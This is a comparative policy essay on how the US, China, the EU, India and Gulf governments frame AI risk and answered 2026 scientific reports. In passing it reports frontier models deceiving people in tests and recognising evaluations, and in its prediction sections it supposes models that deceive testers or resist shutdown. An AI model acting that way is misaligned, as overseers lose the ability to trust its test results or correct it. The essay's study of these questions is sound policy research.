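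The memorandum treats model failure as an engineering problem. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Agencies must prioritise research on both. Researchers who worry about AI systems escaping human control work on much the same problems, but the memorandum's stated purpose for this research is to make AI dependable for the agencies' missions. It never describes a model pursuing its own goals as a threat to the public.

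A commentary from China's Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), presents the memorandum and an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models' cyber abilities, as a change of direction. The title exaggerates the change, since the Action Plan already included security testing a year earlier and the memorandum still orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Fear of rivals and dislike of regulation appear together in the American texts from Vance's speech onwards.

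### Development and security in Chinese texts

Chinese leaders habitually speak of development and security as a pair, with each supporting the other. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. English translators therefore have to choose between the two words, and their choice may make a rule sound more like product safety or more like state security than it does in Chinese.

Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, the same month as the American plan. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards organisation ANSI, describes a 13-point programme that includes infrastructure, data quality, sustainability and agreement on technical standards. One of the plan's main aims is to narrow the digital divide, which may leave poorer countries without access to AI, through international cooperation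 that respects national sovereignty. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* adds that China wants countries to coordinate risk testing, incident response and transparency.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that of the two July plans, the American one warns of adversaries, above all China, while the Chinese one does not mention the United States or any other country. The plans also conflict over the UN, which China wants as the "main channel" for governing AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, had found the same disagreement over the UN in the two countries' policy statements earlier that year.

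*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that, despite its cooperative language, Beijing wants global rules that entrench state control, and that it likes the UN partly because it increasingly believes it can control the organization. The paper also warns that Chinese language models might censor political content wherever people use them. This may be right, but the Action Plan can't settle it, because a government could have written the same document either from a sincere wish to share AI or to gain influence over poorer countries.

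China's domestic rules are better evidence of which harms its officials take seriously. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. They must show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values, do not discriminate and respect individual rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 covers 31 risk categories, including content safety, discrimination and unreliable service. These rules treat companies as the likely cause of harm and state supervision as the remedy.

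The American government also seeks to control what models say. The White House plan would limit federal contracts to developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". Both governments regard politically unacceptable output as a harm, though they disagree about which output is unacceptable. China's rules reach much further because they cover services offered to the public as well as government purchases. The harms that Zhang and colleagues report from the Chinese texts do not include misuse of AI by the Chinese state.

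Chinese officials have also started to plan for AI emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need broad monitoring and prevention. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines for responding to incidents involving generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, the same phases that China uses for natural disasters and epidemics.

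TC260 and China's national computer emergency team updated their AI Safety Governance Framework in the same month. Version 2.0 lists risks including the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons and the loss of human control over AI, and it makes preventing that loss a principle of governance. It also acknowledges that people could misuse open-source models. Officials are to grade each risk by where a system is used, how widely it is used, and how intelligent it is.

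Zhang and colleagues conclude from the emergency plan that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. One entry on a list is weak evidence for this, and the researchers are also promoting a proposal that China require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. They acknowledge that the main weakness in their case is that China's existing measures mostly target content and ordinary security problems. The requirement to register models and pass a security assessment is binding, but the framework that mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of control is not. Officials could have this focus because they think catastrophe is important but remote, or because content is easier to regulate.

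An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws a simpler contrast between Western governments, which present AI as a risk, and China, which presents it as a national mission. It cites China's 2017 development plan, which promised to serve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and, for the West, the EU's AI Act and an American document from 2022. By 2025 the contrast no longer fit either country. The United States' Action Plan promised "a new golden age", and China's standards committee was writing about loss of control.

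### Similar categories and similar tests

The technical texts are much more alike than the diplomatic ones. The weapons and loss-of-control risks in the Chinese framework also appear in the International AI Safety Report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, a state law, covers weapons assistance, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control.

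Methods of testing are converging as well. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework for managing frontier risks. As a model approaches a "yellow line", its developers add protection and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", they may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. One red line concerns models that make harmful biological agents easier to obtain. The framework recommends testing for this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions that American-led research groups created. Chinese and American evaluators who use them can compare their scores directly.

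The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute, tested fifteen Chinese code-writing models in November 2025 and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. Its report refers to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers, which is fairly direct evidence that Chinese evaluators read foreign work. Similar risk categories are weaker evidence, because people in different countries can think of the same dangers. Zhang and colleagues describe other jurisdictions as reaching similar conclusions independently. But Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had signed an international statement on AI emergency preparedness in September 2024, so there was at least one way for ideas to spread between countries. Farrell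 and Payne's suggestion that scientific communities could spread shared views across borders looks plausible here.

The convergence has limits. The Shanghai framework is voluntary and does not come from a ministry. Seventeen Chinese AI companies pledged in December 2024 to test models before release, but outsiders often cannot see the results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing what it found. In the United States, the closest match for China's categories is in state laws like California's, and the federal Action Plan would steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. Federal agencies also worry about weapons and cyberattacks, but loss of control is much less prominent in their texts.

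Governments can test models on dangerous biology with the same questions and still disagree about how likely a biological attack is, as Jervis's hypothesis would suggest.

### A systematic comparison of 31 documents

Anyone who picks a few striking passages from each country can easily find the contrast they expect. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024) compared American, Chinese and EU documents more systematically in *Trust in artificial intelligence*. They started from the OECD's overview of national AI policies, collected texts published by executive bodies between 2015 and 2023, and checked other research to identify the most influential. This left 11 Chinese, 11 American and 9 EU documents. Two researchers then sorted passages into categories covering how people interact with AI and the future governments hope it will bring.

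EU, American and Chinese documents all present AI as a tool for solving social problems and as a capability with military uses, and all treat its risks as manageable, usually through better design, testing and human control. They differ mostly in emphasis. EU documents show the most awareness of risk and insist on human oversight. American documents rely on testing and on systems that can explain their decisions, and they give the most attention to people and AI working as a team. Chinese documents give risks relatively little space and focus on technical flaws that could make a system insecure or unpredictable.

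Schmid and colleagues explain the agreement through "ontological security", an actor's confidence that its identity is stable and continuous. On this account, governments calm their citizens and themselves by describing AI as manageable. This may be true, but the documents would look much the same if officials had examined the risks and judged them manageable.

The method also has weaknesses. The researchers divided the documents equally for coding and discussed unclear cases afterwards, so it is hard to know how often they would have sorted the same passage differently. They chose the three actors partly because English texts were available, and relied on translations for several Chinese documents. Some of the most vivid evidence for the Chinese government's vision, including the idea of AI as a "super assistant", comes from a 2018 report by an institute at Tsinghua University. The sample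 ends in 2023, and the finding that Chinese texts give little space to risk fits poorly with the framework and emergency plans of 2025. This suggests that an outlook drawn from documents can go out of date within two years.

### Audiences and timing

Officials write for particular readers, so it is fairer to compare documents with the same purpose. Kratsios was trying to sell American AI to developing countries in his speech, so dwelling on its dangers would have been odd. Seven months earlier, in a plan for federal agencies, he had put his name to the passage about novel national security risks. China's global plan is for foreign governments, many of which worry about being left behind, while its registration rules are for companies that must satisfy a censor. A reader who compared Kratsios's speech with TC260's framework would conclude that China takes dangerous capabilities much more seriously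 than the US does, while one who compared Li Qiang's plan with NSPM-11 could conclude the opposite.

A policy document may also justify a decision that officials have already made. According to Axios, the US government had blacklisted Anthropic by April 2026. NSPM-11, which includes rules against companies that interfere with military systems, came later. Its published wording is consistent with either a general principle or an attempt to turn a quarrel with one company into policy. Some of the reasoning may never become public, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

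Policy documents are most useful for showing how a government classifies a problem, because they assign it to particular agencies. They are poor evidence of how large the government thinks a risk is. Neither Kratsios's speech nor NSPM-11 gives a probability for any harm, and an official who calls a danger "speculative" may mean that it is unlikely, that the evidence is weak, or that acting on it would be too burdensome.

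### What each outlook predicts

The texts still support some predictions about how each government will read a new finding. But NSPM-11 appeared about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it is not independent evidence of the outlook American officials brought to that model.

Suppose an evaluation shows that a model is much better at hacking than its predecessors. Going by the American texts, US officials will probably accept the result and classify it as a national security matter. They will ask who could steal or misuse the model, try to keep it from rivals, and want their own agencies to have it quickly. This prediction would be wrong if they dismissed the result as speculative or asked an international body to regulate the model. Going by China's framework, Chinese officials will probably treat the result as a reason for more monitoring, more pre-release assessment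 and better emergency plans. In public, they will probably call for coordination through the UN and object if only American allies get access. Dismissing the danger as American marketing would be a departure from that framework.

A finding that a model deceives its testers or resists being shut down will probably divide the two governments more. American officials who speak for the White House abroad will probably call the danger speculative, while defence agencies fund research on controlling their own systems. China already has an official category for loss of control, so its officials can accept the finding without changing position. Their record suggests they will put it into standards and guidance first and set binding limits on development later, if at all.

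The source of the evidence is likely to matter as well. Judging by the American texts, US officials are likely to accept CAISI's findings about Chinese models readily and to be suspicious of anything from the UN. Chinese officials are likely to welcome a UN panel's conclusions, at least in general terms. An unfavourable finding about a Chinese model from the same panel would be a harder test of their acceptance.

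Most of these predictions also follow from national interests. The United States has the leading AI companies, so it has little reason to want a global regulator. China faces American export controls and has good reason to prefer the UN, where many states side with it. A proposal for a binding international cap on frontier development, with reliable inspections, would help to distinguish the influence of interests from that of strategic culture. If interests alone guided both countries, the United States might support the cap because it would preserve the American lead, and China might reject it because it would keep China in second place. The outlooks in the documents suggest the opposite, with the United States refusing on principle and China supporting a UN agreement.

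## Policy documents: the European Union, India and the Gulf states

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models. The European Union, India and the Gulf states mainly regulate, buy or host them, so their officials also worry that a foreign company or government may decide what their citizens can use. Their policy documents differ in legal force. The EU has a binding law, while India's main document is a committee's recommendations. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law yet carry no penalty for companies that ignore it.

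### The harms in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It prohibits some uses of AI and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, though a later regulation revised the timetable for several of those requirements. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk".

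*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, explains what that term covers. (Recitals give the reasons for a European law but do not impose duties.) It first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to public health, threats to democratic processes and security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then adds dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, loss of privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

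The drafters name several causes, including deliberate misuse, models that depart from human intentions, unreliable or unfair models, and the way companies release models. The list is expressly open-ended, but it does not mention unemployment or dependence on foreign suppliers.

Much of this list is not distinctively European. It cites international work for its entries on weapons and control risks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, later helped turn the law into detailed guidance, so European officials who agree with that report are partly agreeing with one of their own advisers.

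### From a capability finding to a legal duty

If a company's tests show that its new general-purpose model can break into well-defended computer networks, the company must go through several steps under the Act.

1. The company works out whether the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the test, which is whether the model has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable tools and benchmarks. The law presumes that it does if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.
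2. If the model qualifies, the company notifies the Commission. It can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, because of some specific characteristic. According to EY (2025), a consultancy, the Commission then decides whether the company has substantiated that claim.
3. If no notification arrives, the Commission can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model that used less computing power, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Reach counts as well as skill, since the criteria reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya include the number of registered end-users.
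4. Once the model is in the class, the company must evaluate it and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* also lists reporting serious incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity among providers' duties.
5. To show that it complies, the company can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

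The company still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the safety framework that a developer writes under the Code. The template uses "unacceptable systemic risk tiers", levels at which a model would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. The developer assigns a model to a tier by considering its test results, the ways attackers might use it, the scale and probability of the harm, and a margin for uncertainty. For cyber offence, METR suggests a tier for models that can carry out attacks of a given sophistication on their own, but companies can change its wording.

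The EU AI Act can therefore place a model in a legal category because of its capabilities before anyone has to estimate the risk. *Recital 111* treats systemic risks as the result of "particularly high capabilities". The developer is the first to estimate probability, and does so later. The Act therefore gives no European estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophic cyberattack, and its many duties do not prove that European officials think one is likely.

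Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that wants to leave the class must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That seems to leave little room for arguing that nobody is likely to misuse a capable model.

Recital 111 also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model could fall below it without becoming any safer, although the presumption based on computing power would still cover that model until the Commission raised the threshold.

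These rules affect how much an outside test matters. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold captured all the frontier models of that time. A result such as AISI's 73 per cent would not change the legal status of a model already in the class, though the developer might move the model to a higher tier in response. The same result could matter much more for a model below the threshold, because a scientific alert might lead the Commission to designate it.

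### Europe's competing aims

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that its main objective is to improve the functioning of the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The EU's most detailed text on dangerous models thus begins with trade, on the reasoning that common rules and public trust will help AI spread.

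European leaders have since talked even more about economic strength. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called AI "a core driver for competitiveness, security and global power", according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026). The EU announced 19 "AI factories", which give small companies and researchers free access to computing power, and planned larger "gigafactories" for training big models.

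These facilities would reduce Europe's dependence on American companies, but they may also make strict rules more expensive for Europe. A government pays little of the direct cost of testing duties it imposes on foreign developers. If Europe gains frontier developers of its own, the same duties will fall on companies it has paid to support. In the contribution rule from the theory section, Europe's c would then rise even if its risk estimate stayed the same.

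Member governments disagreed in Delhi as well. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, praised a move away from the "micromanagement" of some European lawmaking. Austria's representative supported clear and responsible European standards and stressed dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Latvia's representative described industrial-scale interference in recent European Parliament elections through deepfakes, cloned news sites and fake accounts. Disinformation is on the Act's list of harms, but a government that has recently faced such interference may consider it much more likely than others do.

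### India's guidelines

A committee appointed by India's IT ministry wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November. It adapted seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report for India's central bank. Under the best known, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint, all other things being equal. A government explainer from the Press Information Bureau (2026), dated the day before the Delhi summit week began, leaves out those qualifications and presents the guidelines as prioritising innovation over restraint. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, instead summarised them as "do no harm", as quoted in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *India unveils new AI governance guidelines to encourage responsible adoption*.

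The committee sorts risks into six categories:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes and the poisoning of models or data
- bias and discrimination
- failures of transparency
- systemic risks
- loss of control
- threats to national security, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, disinformation and lethal autonomous weapons

It also calls for special protection for children and women. The six categories do not include misuse of AI by the Indian state, or chemical and biological weapons, which are prominent in both the EU's recital and China's safety framework.

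The EU uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from powerful or widely used models, while the Indian committee uses it to mean disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change. If a European official and an Indian official both said that a new model increases systemic risk, the European might mean that it helps people build weapons, and the Indian that India depends too heavily on its maker.

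The Indian text uses "loss of control" in two senses. In one passage it means something like ordinary machine failure, which is handled by human review or, where trading algorithms act too fast for that, by automatic circuit breakers. In another it means advanced systems creating covert protocols and working together in ways that amplify security threats. For both, the committee recommends monitoring, audit trails and human involvement in critical decisions.

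India's AI governance guidelines propose no separate AI law for now. According to the guidelines, existing laws already cover many harms, and ministries can fill gaps with targeted amendments. For example, AI that analyses medical images could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the guidelines recommend that officials review whether the law against prenatal sex selection is adequate. The proposed approach starts with voluntary measures, some of which may later become compulsory.

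### Evidence of harm

India's guidelines call for a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm in India, drawn from a national database of AI incidents. Capability findings are hard to fit into this framework. If a model breaks into a simulated bank during a test, no Indian customer is harmed, so the result would not count as an incident.

Evidence of past harm helps officials learn about common failures but is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose they think a certain disaster is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. Five years without the disaster should lower their probability that it can happen only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent, so they would learn very little from an empty database.

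The committee also allowed for warnings that come before harm. It recommended scenario planning, and its long-term plan provides for new laws based on emerging risks "and capabilities". It also wanted the incident database to include classified intelligence about cyberattacks and other threats. But if officials require evidence of harm before they make a measure binding, they may accept that a test result is alarming and still keep the response voluntary.

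The committee's statement that India needs no separate law, "given the current assessment of risks", also rests on weak evidence, because the database that would inform such an assessment did not yet exist. Weak evidence does not show that the harm is small. The committee recognises this problem and plans to collect better data.

### The case against imported risk lists

In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) explain why data from elsewhere cannot simply fill this gap. Researchers at Ashoka University and their collaborators wrote the paper with funding from the Indian foundation EkStep, so it is evidence of an Indian expert view, not of government policy. They argue that imported lists of AI risks have "contextual blindness". The lists may assume that users have reliable internet access, can read the system's language and deal mainly with commercial services. In India, the salient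 failures often involve public systems that decide who gets a benefit or a loan.

Caste is the clearest example. A lending model trained on the credit histories of urban, upper-caste borrowers may treat their financial habits as the standard for trustworthiness, and so turn down people from other castes even if caste is not an input. Many Indians also use initials to conceal their caste. A privacy rule designed only to hide individual identities could fail to protect that information, and the initials may make discrimination harder for an auditor to detect.

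The researchers count lost benefits as a risk too. If an agricultural adviser helps large farms but fails smallholders with poor connections, it has failed at its public purpose even if it never gives dangerous advice. Counting lost benefits can change a government's decision to contribute. In the earlier example, a government with an estimate of 35.7 per cent valued a safety measure at 35.7 units and would give up 10 units for it. If delaying useful services would also lose benefits worth 30 units, the total loss would be 40, and the same government would refuse.

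A state can therefore be wary of restraint because of the benefits it would forgo, even if it does not doubt the danger. The same concern can justify more safety work when that work would help a system reach people it currently excludes.

Aggarwal and colleagues built their own list by collecting Indian examples, deciding which came from flaws in a system's design, and grouping similar failures. They began with education and lending and arrived at 37 detailed classes. They count something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the system could conceivably remove it.

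They present their list as empirically grounded, but many of the examples are hypothetical. In one, a foreign hacking group slowly corrupts loan records. The researchers say that India has too few documented cases of AI harm. Until there are more, the list will be more useful for deciding where to look for harm than for estimating how often it occurs.

They also exclude existential and catastrophic risks, such as a superintelligent system that escapes human oversight, because they consider them speculative in India's present circumstances. Their definition does not require this exclusion, since a better version could in principle fix a dangerously misaligned system. They keep a category for dangerous capabilities, and their example is a model that gives instructions for harmful biological compounds. They say the excluded risks deserve serious inquiry, so they are limiting their scope rather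 than judging these risks improbable.

The argument about context is strong for bias, since a test in English cannot show how a model treats speakers of smaller Indian languages. It is weaker for cyber capabilities, because software that runs in both London and Mumbai has the same flaws in each city, and a model that can exploit them in one can exploit them in the other. India therefore does not need its own proof of that capability, though it may need its own estimate of the damage.

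### Modi's paperclips

India organised the Delhi summit around "people, planet, and progress", and many speakers discussed unequal access to computing power and the concentration of AI in a few countries. Prime Minister Narendra Modi also spoke about safety. Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1* (2026) records three proposals: a framework for training data that respects data sovereignty, a "glass box" approach in which people can see and verify a system's safety rules, and clear human values to guide AI.

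He illustrated the last with a thought experiment well known in AI safety, in which a machine told only to make paperclips uses all the world's resources to make them. A prime minister who saw AI purely as a tool for development would have had little reason to use this example. It shows that the idea of catastrophic misalignment had reached the top of the Indian government, at least as rhetoric, but one example in a speech is not enough to establish how large he thought the risk was.

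In the same speech he reported that India had 38,000 specialised AI chips (GPUs) and would add 24,000 within six months. The guidelines describe a separate secure cluster of 3,000 chips for "sovereign and strategic applications". S. Krishnan, the IT secretary who later discussed access with American officials, wrote in their foreword that a few global players held most of the world's AI resources. He wrote this months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the foreword is evidence of the belief separate from the act it is meant to explain, as Johnston requires.

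### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and aims to be a world leader in the field by 2031. It issued an AI charter in 2024 with twelve principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and the avoidance of algorithmic bias. It has built its computing plans around American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, and in May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

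This strategy gives the UAE a strong interest in appearing trustworthy to the US government, which controls exports of the chips the UAE needs. Emirati officials therefore have a commercial reason to take model theft and chip diversion seriously, whatever they think of other dangers.

Majed Al Mesmar, head of the UAE's telecommunications and digital government regulator, co-chaired a meeting in Geneva in July 2025 with Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. In their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) called for wider access to computing power, training for countries with little expertise, common standards, and strong risk assessments as models become more capable. They did not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. But they were summarising a discussion among participants from around 170 countries, so the statement does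 not represent the UAE's views alone.

Saudi Arabia connects AI with Vision 2030, its programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. According to Digital Watch, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, said in Delhi that a training initiative had reached more than 1.2 million people in its first year. The kingdom hopes to train 10 per cent of its working population. He also promoted ALLaM, a Saudi language model, as the second-best in Arabic. Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia has turned to American suppliers. Its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Humain promptly announced a large purchase of Nvidia chips.

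The authority's 2023 ethics principles are closer to a European text. They sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from little or none to unacceptable, much as the AI Act does. Saudi officials could borrow this scheme without sharing the EU's political values or creating the same enforceable rights.

Qatar's national AI strategy dates from 2019 and covers education, access to data, employment, business, research and ethics. It is useful for tracing Qatar's economic aims, but because it predates modern chatbots, it is nearly useless for judging what the government thinks about frontier models in 2026.

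Catastrophic risk is largely absent from the Geneva statement and the account of Al-Ghamdi's remarks, but that is almost no evidence of how large either government thinks the risk is. An official who privately feared AI-designed pathogens would have had little reason to bring them up while advertising a language model to other ministers. Gulf governments also discuss much of their security policy in private, and because they have fewer frontier developers to regulate, they have less occasion to discuss these risks publicly.

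### What these outlooks predict

The AI Act, the Code, the Indian guidelines and the speeches in Delhi came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they are a fairer basis than NSPM-11 for predictions about later evidence.

In the earlier example, a test shows that a model is much better at hacking than its predecessors. EU officials will probably ask whether the model is in the systemic-risk class, what its developer has found and which safeguards are in place. This prediction fails if they treat the result mainly as a diplomatic problem, or ask for access without asking about compliance. A correct prediction would still be weak evidence for a European strategic culture, because any regulator applying this law should ask the same questions.

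Indian officials will probably accept the result, worry about banks and other linked public systems, and try to get the model or an equivalent for Indian defenders. They will prefer guidance and existing law to a new statute. If they proposed binding limits on capabilities before anyone had suffered harm, that would count against this reading of the guidelines.

The UAE will probably seek early access and offer itself as a secure place to run the model, while avoiding a public dispute with Washington. Saudi Arabia will likely do something similar, with more emphasis on Arabic models and domestic training. These predictions are low-confidence and are based almost entirely on commercial interests. There is too little material here to make a separate prediction for Qatar.

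If the test instead finds that a model deceives its evaluators, the EU and India can accept the result without changing their risk categories, because both already recognise loss of control. The EU can tie the result to a developer's legal duties. India will probably respond with human oversight and voluntary testing, at least at first. The texts do not support a confident prediction for the Gulf states.

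A finding of caste bias would show the differences in outlook more clearly. Suppose a widely used American model gives worse financial advice to people with surnames associated with lower castes. Aggarwal and colleagues would give this high priority, and Indian officials already have a category for it. European officials have one too, but they may never test for caste. American federal officials, who removed diversity from their risk framework, may be reluctant to treat it as a safety problem.

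EU officials care about more than privacy and discrimination, so "rights" can be a misleading summary of their outlook. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Commission statement that lists fundamental rights alongside chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The four main risks in the Code include harmful manipulation but neither discrimination nor privacy.

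"Development" describes much of India's policy, but Indian officials also discuss border security, classified threats and machines with the wrong goals. "Sovereignty" is even less precise. Modi included control over data in it, the EU includes computing power on European soil, the UAE treats it as compatible with hosting American companies on a huge scale, and Kratsios used the word to sell American AI.

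The EU, India and the Gulf states all depend on foreign models, though to different degrees, so comparing them is a rough version of the earlier test, which compares states with similar stakes. European officials might respond to a powerful new American model by demanding evidence of compliance, Indian officials by asking who has been excluded, and Gulf officials by offering to host it. If so, their outlooks may help explain the difference, beyond what their interests explain, unless it is due to differences in legal power and money.

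## Natural comparison: how states answered the same scientific reports

In 2026 governments received two scientific assessments of AI, the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February and the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report in July. Their replies are better evidence than policy documents written for different purposes, because officials were responding to the same texts. But this was not an experiment, since nobody asked every government the same questions and some said nothing.

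### The February report

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. AI agents could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that state-associated groups and other attackers were using AI tools in cyber operations. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

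The International AI Safety Report is much less definite about what happens next. It says progress up to 2030 could stall, continue or accelerate sharply. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report recommends no policies, so a government could accept every finding and still choose to wait.

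Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. They included China, the EU, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not the United States or Qatar. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. Nominating an expert therefore reveals little about a government's risk estimate.

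### The American refusal and the Delhi declaration

The United States backed the first edition, in 2025, but Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the country declined to back the second. He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which the first edition named, did not respond when a journalist asked why.

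One possible reason is that officials disagreed with the content, although the Trump administration should have found the second edition easier to accept than the first. Bengio and colleagues note that the new edition was narrower than the old one, which had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The administration had told its own standards institute to delete diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Much of what remained in the report, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, also appears in America's AI Action Plan. The chapters on manipulation and loss of control may have been less welcome.

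A second possible explanation is that the United States was retreating from international commitments in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Kratsios's rejection in Delhi of global AI governance is consistent with this explanation, although it doesn't quite fit this case because the report doesn't set any rules. Officials may have thought that signing would lend support to the series of international summits that produced the report.

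The reversal is also poor evidence of a lasting American strategic culture, because the two decisions largely came from different administrations. The first edition was published in January 2025, the month Trump took office, after more than a year of preparation under Joe Biden.

Yet later in February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration, so the United States was evidently willing to endorse an international text on AI, even alongside China. Governments can bargain over the wording of a summit declaration, but they could only comment on drafts of the scientific report, whose writers had full discretion over its content. The United States may have been objecting to this lack of control more than to any particular finding. Refusing to endorse the declaration would also have been awkward, because the United States was promoting American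 AI to the other governments at the summit.

The report drew on American expertise despite the refusal. Its writers included researchers at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and its industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Other governments therefore still had most of the evidence, though without a sign that Washington accepted it.

### India's foreword

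Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword titled "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" for the report. He approved of model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches those thresholds. He called the world's methods of managing AI risk immature and wanted the gaps in evidence addressed "alongside innovation". He wrote that safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and other developing countries, and that they need fair access to computing power and data.

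Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, also wrote a foreword. He argued that a shared understanding of AI capabilities would build trust and so help people adopt the technology. Neither minister questioned any of the findings, and both linked safety to goals their governments already had.

Vaishnaw's approval of capability thresholds goes further than India's guidelines would suggest, because the guidelines emphasize evidence of harm and thresholds take effect before anyone is hurt. But he had good reason to be gracious about the report, since India was about to host the summit where it would be presented.

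### The July report

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members, who come from 33 countries, in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. They presented the preliminary report on 6 July in Geneva, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Setting the Scene*, the UN transcript of that session, contains their summary of the findings and the first replies from governments.

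Bengio told the delegates that there is still no known technical way to guarantee that AI systems will follow human instructions. He also said that frontier models have deceived people in tests and recognised that they were being tested. Ressa described a model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same skill could help an attacker or someone trying to repair the system.

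Other members presented very different harms. Computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in a few companies and countries. People find AI-generated false claims as persuasive as true ones. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel found employment declines among young American workers in some jobs exposed to AI but almost no effect so far in Denmark, and it did not predict mass unemployment.

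The panel also reported benefits. An AI system had helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified.

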